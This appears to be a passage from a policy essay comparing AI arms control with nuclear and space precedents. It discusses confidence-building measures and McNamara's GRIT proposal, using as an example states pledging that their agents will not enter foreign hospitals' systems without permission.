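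Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that the nuclear comparison doesn't fit AI in every respect. Governments built nuclear weapons, which need large physical plants, while private companies are building AI and improving it in laboratories and computing clusters. AI also changes so fast that negotiators might finish a treaty about systems that nobody uses any more. They accept that it may be too early for AI arms control, and suggest that states begin with confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce risk through openness instead of setting limits. Notice and incident channels are measures of this kind, so the nuclear and space comparisons lead to much the same first steps.

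McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, adds that the difficulty of making nuclear weapons helped support the taboo against them. Governments guard nuclear weapons closely, whereas people can easily copy many AI technologies. Space is the closer match for the hospital case because a repair craft and a repair agent both have to get close to the thing they are meant to help, and either could damage it once there. A nuclear warhead has no protective use that requires this kind of access.

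McNamara's most useful suggestion is a Cold War idea called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT, in which one state makes a modest concession without waiting for a treaty, keeps to it, and presses others to respond. He thinks the European Union is the most likely to go first, since it trails in AI and cares less about military advantage. But for the same reasons, a promise of restraint from the EU would change little, just as most of the countries that gave up missile tests had never planned any. The United States or China could start by promising that its agents will not enter foreign hospitals without permission. Keeping that promise would prevent very little protective work, since an agency that finds a flaw can nearly always tell the hospital instead.
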